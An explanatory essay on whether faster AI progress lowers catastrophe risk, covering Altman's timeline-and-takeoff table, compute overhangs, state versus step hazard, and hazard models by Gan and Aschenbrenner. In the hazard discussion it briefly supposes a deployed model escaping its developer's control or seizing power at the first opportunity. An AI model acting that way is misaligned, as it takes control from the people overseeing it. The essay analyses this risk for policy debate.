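# Arguments that faster AI progress is safer than slower progress

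## What does it mean to say that faster AI progress is safer?

Some people who think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe also think that building it sooner would make the catastrophe less likely. The usual advice about dangerous technology is to take more time. In July 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, called for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. Defenders of faster progress doubt that the extra time would help much. It might pass before there is anything dangerous to study, or chips might accumulate in the meantime, or careless competitors might catch up.

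### Basic terms

AI companies train and run their models on compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes a frontier company as dividing its compute among paying customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. Safety research includes alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Models can also do AI research, so each generation can speed up work on the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

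A timeline is how long it takes until AI matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, whether in weeks or in decades. One can be short and the other long. For example, AI might match the experts in three years and then take another twenty to far surpass them. Writers also define the start of takeoff differently. Gan's takeoff period begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it dominates top experts. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take a year and a half at full speed.

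An overhang is a stock of unused inputs, usually compute, that would let capability jump once a limit goes away. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures it by how quickly the leading companies could raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and had permission. A lead is how many months one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. A pause halts the growth of frontier capability for a set time or until some condition is met, while pacing slows that growth by rule or agreement.

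The remaining terms concern danger. A hazard rate is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over that time is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. State hazard builds up with each month spent at a given capability level, since a deployed model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it runs. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan compares these two hazards to the dangers of a mountain expedition, where each day spent high up carries a risk and so does each stretch climbed. Safety productivity is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard, and nobody has measured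 it.

### The claim and the claims beside it

Write C for an AI catastrophe, which Gan takes to be an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The claim is then an inequality:

P(C | faster progress) < P(C | slower progress)

People can agree that faster AI progress is safer than slower progress while disagreeing about how dangerous either is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent if progress is fast and 70 percent if it is slow accepts the claim, as does someone whose estimates are 2 and 3 percent.

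Believing that the risk from AI is small does not imply that faster progress is safer than slower progress. If the chance of catastrophe is negligible at any speed, a slowdown can do little to reduce it, and the case for speed can rest on convenience or profit. For that reason, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets aside the objection that the risk is small in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He asks instead what someone can say against restraint if they grant that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity loses control of AI unless it slows down. Arguments that speed lowers risk are answers to that question.

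The claim that the benefits of faster progress justify the risk is easy to confuse with the claim that faster progress is safer, because people who take catastrophe seriously make both. Suppose the fast path carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and the slow path 15 percent. Someone could still prefer the fast path if advanced AI would cure diseases that kill people while they wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues this way from the interests of people now alive, comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. That conclusion depends on weighing benefits against risks, and it can be right even if speed makes AI more dangerous.

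Another version of the claim concerns total existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin from any source. Safe superintelligence might protect people from engineered pandemics or nuclear war. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) allows that an earlier arrival might reduce total risk if the danger from other future technologies is larger than the danger from AI, or growing. Faster progress could then raise the risk from AI while lowering the total. This version is closer to the inequality above than Bostrom's is, because it is about risk, but here C means existential catastrophe from any source.

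Labels are a poor guide to people's positions in this debate. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, criticizes recent papers by Bostrom and by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as "accelerationism". Yet Bostrom's paper recommends a pause before full deployment, and Gan cites Amodei among those who proposed pacing in 2026.

### What is supposed to go faster?

"Faster progress" can mean that human-level AI arrives earlier, that chip production grows faster, that companies release their systems to the public sooner, or that takeoff is quicker. An argument for one of these can be an argument against another.

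If human-level AI arrives while chips are scarce, less spare computing power is available to improve it further. Someone who worries about this spare computing power, known as an overhang, therefore has a reason to want better algorithms sooner and more chips later. This is why critics objected when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, later planned to raise money for chip manufacturing.

Releasing AI systems early is different from developing them quickly, since a company can release what it has and still be in no hurry to build the next model. Altman argued for gradual public release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in February 2023. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the essay defines as AI systems "generally smarter than humans".) He argued that if companies put successively stronger systems into use,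 people and governments can learn from each one and adjust while the stakes are fairly low. In a reply titled *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) pointed out that a real gradualist would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and alignment researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing another. I think his logic is right, because the case for gradual release supports small steps but does little to establish how quickly they should follow one another.

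People who argue that faster AI progress is safer disagree about takeoff speed, which is how quickly the first dangerous systems are followed by far stronger ones. Those who count on warnings and practical experience want a long interval between the two. Others worry mainly about state hazard, and they want the interval to be short because each month in it adds danger.

"Faster AI progress" can also mean either that some developers speed up or that all of them do. Suppose a careful company is twelve months ahead of a careless one. If only the careful company moves faster, its lead grows. If both double their pace, the careless company covers the same gap in six months. An argument for keeping careful developers ahead is therefore an argument for making them faster relative to careless ones, and a general acceleration could shorten their lead.

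### Altman's two-by-two

The best-known statement of the claim is a short passage in Altman's essay. AGI could come soon or far in the future, and the takeoff from the first AGI to much more powerful successors could be slow or fast, which makes four combinations.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | AGI soon, then a gradual climb (the combination Altman calls safest) | AGI soon, then a sudden jump |
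| Long timeline | AGI much later, then a gradual climb | AGI much later, then a sudden jump |

Altman wrote for OpenAI that "many of us" think a short timeline with a slow takeoff is the safest combination. With a short timeline, he argued, coordination seems easier and takeoff is likely to be slower because there is less of a compute overhang. A slow takeoff leaves more time to work out by experiment how to make AI safe, and more time for society to adapt. He did not explain why short timelines help coordination, though he observed in a note to the essay that building AGI seems to need huge amounts of compute, so the world will know who is working on it. Defenders of the view usually add that only a few companies are now at the frontier, and that more will join them if the work takes longer.

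Taken by itself, a long timeline with a slow takeoff looks better than the combination Altman chose, because the takeoff is just as gradual and there are more years to prepare for it. His preference makes sense only if waiting makes a sudden takeoff more likely or agreement harder, and if that harm outweighs the benefit of the extra years. His argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that early arrival helps cause a gradual takeoff, which the essay asserts in half a sentence.

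No one can simply choose a combination from the table, either. A company can shorten the timeline by doing more research, but it has much less control over the speed of takeoff, which depends heavily on how the technology behaves and on what everyone else does. A company that acts on Altman's reasoning but is wrong about the link between short timelines and slow takeoff would get a short timeline and a fast takeoff, the combination that leaves the least time.

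But Altman also wrote in the essay that developers will probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. At some point, the most advanced developers might agree to limit the growth of the compute used to create new models.

### Slower than what?

An argument that speed is safer may succeed against one kind of slowdown and fail against another. Even a pause, the simplest alternative, can take different forms. Under one rule that Gan analyses, all compute goes to serving customers during the pause. Step hazard stops, but state hazard continues and dedicated safety research stops too, so the pause achieves little. Under another rule, the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research, so an objection to the first pause may not apply.

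A steady slowdown spreads the same advances over more months, so state hazard has longer to build up. On Gan's definitions, step hazard stays the same unless safety research lowers it. But a steady slowdown has no single date when a limit lifts and stored compute comes into use. The overhang argument is strongest against a pause that ends suddenly.

Another version of the claim is that AI should advance quickly now and slow down later. Bostrom finds that for many settings of his models the best course is to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who favour this approach agree that slower progress is safer at the end, but dispute when to slow down. Alexander describes it as burning timeline now to get a little more later, and he doubts all three conditions it depends on: haste now must create more time later,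 a little of that later time must be worth a lot of time now, and everyone involved must play their part, including companies that have to give up profitable products at the critical moment.

Slowing down can apply to only some AI work. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, includes cases where researchers move from riskier projects to other work, or halt one category of system until they are highly confident it is safe. A company can also slow down alone. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a company uses its months of advantage to work on safety and stays in front, from dropping out of the race and falling behind.

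Whether faster progress is safer also depends on when it happens. One alignment researcher told Alexander that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did by 2023. The two judgments are consistent because the effect of an extra month depends on what researchers can do with it.

### The four main arguments

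The overhang argument is that delay lets unused compute accumulate, which a later developer could use to make a sudden jump in capability. Altman relied on this argument in 2023. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects it as a reason to advance capabilities, partly because people already have such strong incentives of money and prestige to advance them that any further excuse deserves extra suspicion.

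The warning argument is that early, weak systems reveal problems while mistakes are still survivable. OpenAI bases its case for gradual release on this argument. Alexander grants that researchers might do better work on more advanced models, but those he spoke to said they already had enough work to do on the existing ones.

Others argue that speed keeps careful developers ahead of careless ones, who would otherwise set the pace and decide how much caution to take. Alexander remarks that the people who say this usually consider themselves careful. Grace answers that being first does not help a developer who does not know how to make the system safe. Carlsmith takes a middle position. He supports efforts to restrain AI development when safety requires it, but worries that some would unwisely give authoritarian governments an advantage.

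The last argument is that a short dangerous period is better than a long one because state risk accumulates for as long as the period lasts. Gan credits the distinction between state and step risks to Bostrom's 2014 work. In Gan's model, delay does add state risk, but safety research also lowers the hazard of every later AI model, so whether delay is safer overall depends on how productive safety research is.

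## Does a shorter dangerous period mean less total risk?

The case for hurrying through a dangerous period rests on a distinction Bostrom drew in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Moving faster reduces state hazard, which builds up over time, but not step hazard, which comes from the transition itself. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives asteroid strikes as an example of state hazard, because the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely it is that a large one hits. Bostrom compared step hazard to the danger of crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the risk.

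Bostrom's state hazards were the dangers humanity lives with before superintelligence exists, and his step was the creation of superintelligence. He thought the step was much more dangerous. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, this is a big part of why he considered fast computer hardware progress undesirable.

The argument for faster AI applies the distinction within the AI transition itself. On this view, the world is in a dangerous state while companies run systems that could do enormous harm and that nobody yet knows how to make safe, so it is better to spend less time in that state. Some of the danger from AI probably does grow with the time spent there, such as the chance that a deployed model escapes its developer's control. But if a training run produces a model that will seize power at the first opportunity, doing the run a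 year later makes no difference unless somebody learns something in the meantime.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the dangerous period lasts T months. State hazard is h a month, and the advances made during the period carry a total step hazard of k. The cumulative hazard is then

H = hT + k

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), as before.

The following table uses invented numbers. State hazard is 0.02 a month, step hazard is 0.3, and the choice is between finishing in 18 months and in 30.

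| Path | State hazard | Step hazard | H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 48% |
| 30 months, nothing learned | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 59% |
| 30 months, all hazards 40% lower | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 42% |

If nobody learns anything in the extra year, it raises the probability of catastrophe by 11 points. But H only has to fall from 0.90 to 0.66 for the two paths to be equally dangerous, which is a cut of about 27 percent. If the extra year lets researchers cut all the hazards by more than that, the slower path is safer. (The cut has to hold on average over the whole 30 months, so a discovery in the last week would not be enough.)

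The size of the necessary cut depends on how much of the danger is state hazard. Suppose h is only 0.005 and k is 0.57. The 18-month path still has a 48 percent chance of catastrophe, but the 30-month path has a 51 percent chance, and a cut of 8 percent is enough to offset the difference. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous the fast path is but disagree about delay, because one thinks the danger comes from running the models and the other thinks it comes from building them.

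A constant h is also unrealistic, since stronger models are more dangerous to have around. Gan handles this by adding up the hazard over capability levels instead of over months:

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

F is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and t′(F) is the number of months the developer spends per unit of capability at level F. Only the state-hazard term contains t′(F), so only it depends on speed. Without any safety research, the state hazard in Gan's main scenario rises 1,200-fold, from 0.00235 a month at the start to 2.82 a month at the end. Someone who accepts these numbers has a strong reason to spend as little time as possible with the most capable models while they remain unprotected, but hardly any reason to rush through the early ones.

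### Economic growth and the time of perils

Economists have worked out the most detailed version of the argument, though for technology in general and not only for AI. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modelled an economy with two sectors. One makes ordinary consumption goods. The other makes safety, which covers everything from treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons to protection against leaks from laboratories. Workers and scientists can go into either. The hazard rate is

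hazard = δ × C^ε ÷ Z^β

where C is total consumption, Z is total safety output and δ is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β how strongly safety lowers it. If ε were 1.2 and β were 1, for example, an economy that doubled both its consumption and its safety would end up with a hazard about 15 percent higher. In a growing economy that always spends the same share on safety, the hazard would then rise without limit.

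Aschenbrenner doubts that the share would stay the same. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they put more of their resources into safety, even if they care little about the distant future. When ε is moderately larger than β, the hazard can rise for a while and then fall. Aschenbrenner calls this dangerous period a "time of perils", an idea he traces to Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit. Faster growth raises the hazard at first because society reaches the dangerous technologies sooner, but society also gets past them sooner, which improves its chance of surviving in the long run. If ε is far larger than β and research quickly runs into diminishing returns, catastrophe may be unavoidable at any speed.

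The equation for the hazard rate is mostly guesswork. *existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it a vast simplification with little empirical evidence behind it. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner assumes consumption drives the risk, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. If so, there is no strong reason to expect them to fall as people get richer. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of conquest can push even a rich country to develop dangerous technology. It is hard to see why wealth alone would make AI developers careful, since the companies and countries at the frontier are already among the richest in the world.

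In a later paper with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let the hazard depend directly on technology, which deals with part of Thorstad's objection. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner set it out in conference slides in January 2025, the basic model has a technology level A and a hazard δ(A) at each level. The cumulative hazard over all future time is

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed at A) dA

This is the state-hazard term from Gan's equation, extended to all technology and to the whole future. Moving faster through any range of technology levels makes X smaller. If X is infinite, though, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary speedup doesn't change that. The paper also finds no general answer for the case where progress speeds up now and later slows down enough to cancel the gain, because we would then spend less time at lower levels of technology and more at higher ones, which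 may be more dangerous.

In the same model, if technology stops for good at a level with some hazard, catastrophe eventually happens because the hazard never goes away. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". That is true over an infinite future, but the catastrophe could take a long time to arrive. Suppose, again with an invented number, that the hazard at today's level of technology is 0.1 percent a year. A century of standing still would then carry a risk of about 10 percent. If people used the century to prepare for an AI transition that would otherwise have a 48 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, waiting would lower the total risk if it cut the cumulative hazard of the transition by more than about 15 percent. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* made a similar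 objection. If the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high, as it may be with AI, speeding through the peak might not be worth it, and people could try to lower the peak by spending more on safety without slowing growth.

The model so far assumes that nobody responds to the danger. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner add policy, the result depends on how governments set it. In one example, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by the laxity of policy, and laxity falls with time t as 1/(1+t)², regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1+t)^0.5, cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows as (1+t)^1.5, cumulative hazard is infinite and humanity has no chance of surviving, because policy tightens too slowly for that rate of growth.

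A planner who sets policy optimally gets the opposite result, for two reasons. Faster progress makes society richer, and a richer society gives up more consumption for safety. People who expect faster growth also have more to lose, so the planner is stricter today at the same level of technology. Real legislatures are probably somewhere between this planner and the fixed calendar, and the argument for speed is weaker the closer they are to the calendar.

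### What if speed is itself dangerous?

Total step hazard depends on how far technology advances, not on how quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a hazard proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, as in ordinary step hazard, doubling the pace doubles the monthly hazard and halves the number of months, so the total stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace quadruples the monthly hazard and halves the number of months, so the total doubles.

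This could happen with AI. A company that doubles its pace might start training its next model before it has finished testing the last one, or run so many experiments at once that nobody notices which of them is going wrong. In the invented example above, setting ζ to 2 changes the step hazard from a constant 0.3 to 0.3 × 18/T. The 18-month path still has an H of 0.66. A 9-month path now has an H of 0.78 because its step hazard has doubled, and a 30-month path has the same H because its longer duration adds state hazard. Both carry a 54 percent chance of catastrophe. The safest length is about 16 months, and the risk is higher for any path shorter or longer than that.

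Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that there can be a best speed of this kind. In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they explain that this rate can be finite when hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is a good argument against stopping for ever, but it leaves open whether AI is now advancing faster or slower than the safest rate.

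The 2025 slides also give the conditions under which the result applies to AI. Someone who cares only about cumulative risk should prefer faster AI development if AI will soon speed up technological progress in general, if hazard rises at most about proportionally with the pace of development, and if policymakers strike the best balance between consumption and safety. According to the slides, the result does not bear on how strictly to regulate AI deployment or whether to slow particular kinds of AI. The second exception is large because most proposals to slow AI down are about one kind, frontier models. The result assumes that all technologies speed up together, including those that make the others safe, so it no longer applies if capability research speeds up and alignment research does not.

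Popular versions of the argument tend to leave this out. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, used the 2024 paper to suggest that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. It argued that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the danger. That is right if developers complete all ten steps on either schedule, but people who want to slow down think developers would skip some of them on the five-year schedule.

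### When safety research yields nothing

Gan's model covers only the takeoff period and makes the effect of safety research explicit. In his scenario, compute doubles every six months, and at full speed a company uses 50 percent of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles its speed. The AI models also speed up this research, making it ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start for the same compute. Together these effects make research 28 times as fast over 18 months, and progress through the upper half of the capability range takes only the last three months.

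Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard rate at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

where k(F) is now the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them. How quickly S grows for a given amount of research depends on safety productivity.

Gan proves that if S does not grow at all and there is some state hazard, holding capability research to a smaller constant share of compute makes catastrophe more likely. The company spends longer at every level of capability without gaining any protection. The result also holds if safety research yields very little.

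Compute floors, for example, reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. In Gan's version, this leaves 7.7 percent of compute for capability research, and the dangerous period lasts 30 months instead of 18. If the safety research is useless, the floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, from 75 percent to about 80.

The increase is small for such a long delay because of where the extra time falls. From Gan's formula for the dates, about eleven of the twelve extra months come before capability is halfway up the scale, where the models are less dangerous. By the end, compute has grown so much that the slowed company takes only about 1.3 times as long over each gain as it would at full speed. Another rule, which makes companies do their capability research with old models, adds its delay near the end. It raises the probability of catastrophe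 by 16.8 points if safety research is useless. (Pauses need a separate calculation, since compute goes on growing while the company waits.)

A modest amount of useful research would reverse the result for compute floors. To bring the risk back from 80 to 75 percent, the extra time and compute would have to cut cumulative hazard by about 15 percent. When Gan repeats the comparison with ten versions of effective safety research, the floors lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), he notes that whether slower research raises or lowers the risk does not depend on people's preferences.

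Gan describes the magnitudes in his scenario as "judgments, not estimates", and nobody has measured any of the hazards. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project. He also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers, which give medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and everything else stayed in proportion, useless compute floors would raise it to just under 12 percent. Gan also assumes that half of the hazard at full speed is state hazard. If all of it were step hazard, the floors would add no risk.

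### Does the danger end when the transition does?

Gan's main calculation stops counting hazard once AI beats the top experts. He justifies this by supposing that AI that capable, if humans still control it, could help align its successors. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* similarly assumes that superintelligence either causes a catastrophe or can prevent all others.

If danger continues after the transition, finishing sooner also means that the next dangerous period starts sooner. If the monthly hazard is h during the transition and r afterwards, then over a fixed ten years, each month taken off the transition replaces a month at h with a month at r. With h at 0.02 and r at 0.005, finishing a year earlier lowers cumulative hazard by 0.18. With r at 0.03, it raises cumulative hazard by 0.12. Shortening the transition therefore helps only if the monthly hazard is lower afterwards.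 It might be, if the first company to finish uses its AI to protect everyone else. But if a dozen companies and governments soon have equally strong systems, and some of them are careless, the world after the transition could easily be more dangerous.

Slowing down near the end is also more useful when the danger lasts. Gan finds that it can be worthwhile in this case, because the safety knowledge researchers gain during the slowdown reduces risk throughout the period that follows.

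The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner describe a more pessimistic possibility in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They consider a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In one version of their model, the hazard of extinction is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. As consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by the same amount every year, and faster growth makes it rise faster. The dangerous period never ends in this version, so faster growth can't shorten it.

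The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *On the value of advancing progress* (2024) that the benefit of bringing progress forward depends on how humanity ends. A standard argument holds that if everything happens a year earlier, people are permanently better off because they are always a year further ahead. Ord first considers the case where humanity ends on a fixed date whatever people do. Advancing progress by a year then removes a year at today's quality of life and adds one at the final quality, which could be much higher. If a year now is worth 1 and a year at the end is worth 5, humanity gains 4.

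But progress may itself cause humanity's end, for example if some future technology destroys whoever invents it. In that case the end comes a year earlier too. Nothing makes up for the missing year, so humanity loses 1.

A technology that always destroys its inventors is pure step hazard. Reaching it a year sooner does not change the probability of catastrophe, but everyone dies a year earlier. People who would die of old age during the wait have a reason to see it differently. So showing that speed does not raise the probability of catastrophe is not enough to show that speed is harmless.

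Ord thinks the general case for advancing progress does not stand, because people know too little about how progress affects extinction. He suggests either finding out more or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. One way to do the second with AI is to move compute from customers to safety research and leave capability research alone, a rule Gan calls a safety floor. Customers get slower or scarcer service, but the AI transition takes no longer, so the probability of catastrophe does not go up even if the safety research turns out to be useless.

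## Would slowing down store up a sudden jump in capability?

Chip makers would probably keep improving their products while AI companies paused. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) explains why this worries people by imagining a five-year worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so as soon as it ends, companies can train models with far more compute than anyone has used before. Capabilities then rise extremely fast, perhaps in a single jump.

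The ban would have replaced many small steps with one large one. Safety researchers would have had less time to work with each new generation of models, and society would have had less time to get used to it before the next arrived. Heninger writes that if people knew such catch-up growth would follow a pause, it might be better not to pause now and to hope that a shortage of compute keeps progress smooth. Some supporters of slowing down share this worry. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could make takeoff very fast once the agreement ends.

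### Chips, money and ideas

The compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, a five-year ban would store up ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. But only part of the past growth came from better chips, and the rest came from companies spending much more on them. During a pause, better hardware, money that investors are willing to spend, and ideas for getting more out of the same compute can all accumulate.

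The effects of these stocks multiply together. Suppose, as a deliberately alarming example, that large training runs are paused for three years. By the end, a dollar buys 64 times as much computing, better algorithms make each unit of compute 64 times as effective, and the largest affordable budget has doubled every year, growing eightfold. The first training run after the pause is then equivalent to one 64 × 64 × 8, or about 33,000, times as large as the last run before it. The figure would be 512 if the pause also stopped research on algorithms, and 64 if investors had not raised their budgets either.

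Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, guessed in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023 that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He cited estimates by the research group Epoch that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, while better training algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If both trends continued during a twelve-month cap on training runs, the first run after the cap could have about ten times the effective compute of the last run before it.

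Developers can often make a finished model more capable by giving it better instructions or connecting it to other software, and neither requires a new training run. Under a cap on training runs, these improvements would continue gradually, so they would add little to the jump in capability when the cap is lifted.

### Catching up or carrying on

The size of the jump depends on how fast AI progresses after a pause. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models. In one, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause, and companies catch up with it as soon as they are allowed to. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause leaves capabilities permanently a year behind. The table shows the largest training run under each model, relative to the start of a 12-month pause, assuming compute would otherwise double every six months.

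| Months since the pause began | No pause | Full catch-up | Old rate resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 1, then 4 | 1 |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 24 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

If companies catch up fully as soon as the pause ends, compute jumps fourfold and there is no delay after month 12. If they only resume the old rate, there is no jump and everything arrives a year later. Stein-Perlman thinks the actual outcome would fall somewhere between these two but doesn't know where. For example, if companies took a year to catch up, they would have to increase compute sixteenfold that year, doubling it every three months instead of every six.

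Whether a company could use four times the compute straight away depends partly on what it learns from smaller runs. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same amount of compute would have been. If it would have been much weaker, developers need more than chips to make large gains in capability. He also expects a very large run to go better if the company did a run a tenth of the size a year earlier, and a company coming out of a pause wouldn't have had that practice.

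The two models also have opposite implications for leads. If a company that pauses alone can fully catch up, it recovers its position when it resumes, although a rival may have passed it in the meantime. If it resumes at the old rate, it loses the whole year. So the stronger the complaint that a pause stores up a jump, the weaker the complaint that it throws away a lead, because each month of progress the company recovers is part of the jump and not part of the lost lead.

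Even a large overhang causes a jump only if the limit disappears suddenly. A law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival country's success. If the limit stays in place and nobody can evade it, the unused compute does no harm. Raising the limit gradually would also avoid the jump. After the 12-month pause in the table, regulators could let the largest permitted run double every four months. The limit would then take two more years to catch up with the old curve, and developers would not skip any levels.

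A pause may become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models an agreement between a leader and a follower to stop advancing. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated. After both have complied for 24 months, it would need 5.7 months, so the leader would have about half as much time to respond.

These arguments don't apply to every way of slowing down. Stein-Perlman points out that making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas does not create a stock of compute that a later decision could release.

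### Using up the overhang early

Altman prefers a short timeline and a slow takeoff, a view that turns the argument about pauses into a reason to move faster. If unused compute is dangerous, it may be better for the leading company to use it now, even if powerful AI then arrives sooner.

The full version of Altman's argument adds that in a gradual takeoff, developers could use each generation of models to help align the next, which is easier if the next is only slightly more capable. But a gradual takeoff would also give more companies time to build powerful systems, which is a danger in itself. Defenders reply that if AI arrives early, those companies will mostly be today's leaders, who at least say they take the risk seriously.

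The argument also depends on early arrival making a gradual takeoff more likely. People who developed this case in detail in 2023 could point out that the few frontier companies were all Western, which would make it easier to agree to go slowly. They also thought the overhang was smaller then than it would be later, since a new chip technology, a surge in investment or the end of a moratorium could suddenly make far more compute available.

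For the argument to hold, time during takeoff has to be worth more than the time lost beforehand. Defenders say it is, because researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, governments tend to act on dangers they can already see, and people adapt to AI by living with it. The early stages also have to be survivable. Companies would need to stop when tests revealed a dangerous capability, and models too weak to be dangerous would need to be good enough at alignment research to help. If alignment is too hard for such models to help, a gradual takeoff could still end in catastrophe.

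In an online debate in 2023, one participant guessed that making AI look a year more advanced would bring the end date forward by only half a year, because better AI products speed up fundraising, chip improvements and the training of researchers by less than a year. On this estimate, we lose a year now and get half a year back later, so we break even if later time is twice as valuable. The participant thought later time was more valuable, but still judged that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

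The half-year figure is a midpoint between Stein-Perlman's two models. In one, progress always returns to an underlying curve, so a burst of progress now has no effect on the end date. In the other, later progress builds on whatever level AI has reached, so the burst brings the end date forward by a full year. Another participant examined data on AI and other technologies and found that a large advance did not slow the percentage rate of progress afterwards. This finding fits the full-year figure better than the half-year one, but the dataset was small and the analysis was not statistically rigorous.

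### When spending reaches its limit

Lukas Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, explains how faster progress now could make takeoff slower. At first, training runs grow because companies spend more on them and because each dollar buys more compute. Once the largest run costs as much as anyone is willing to pay, only cheaper compute can make runs much larger, so growth slows. Reaching that limit sooner brings the slowdown forward. But this helps only if transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world drastically) needs so much compute that it arrives after spending has peaked.

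An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that companies will never pay more than 64 times today's budget for a training run, and that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years. Budgets reach the limit in four years if they double every eight months (the fast path), and in six years if they double every year (the slow path). The last column for each path gives the time from the arrival of powerful AI until companies can train with four times as much compute.

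| Compute needed for powerful AI, relative to today | Fast spending: arrival | Fast spending: next fourfold increase | Slower spending: arrival | Slower spending: next fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 2 years | 1 year | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 256 times | 4 years | 4 years | 5.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 1,024 times | 8 years | 4 years | 8 years | 4 years |

If powerful AI needs 16 times today's compute, fast spending makes it arrive earlier but also shortens the time to the next increase. If it needs 256 times, fast spending makes it arrive 1.3 years earlier and the next increase take 1.3 years longer, as Altman's view requires. If it needs 1,024 times, it arrives on the same date with fast or slow spending, but fast spending still gives researchers more time with the models just below that level, because those arrive sooner.

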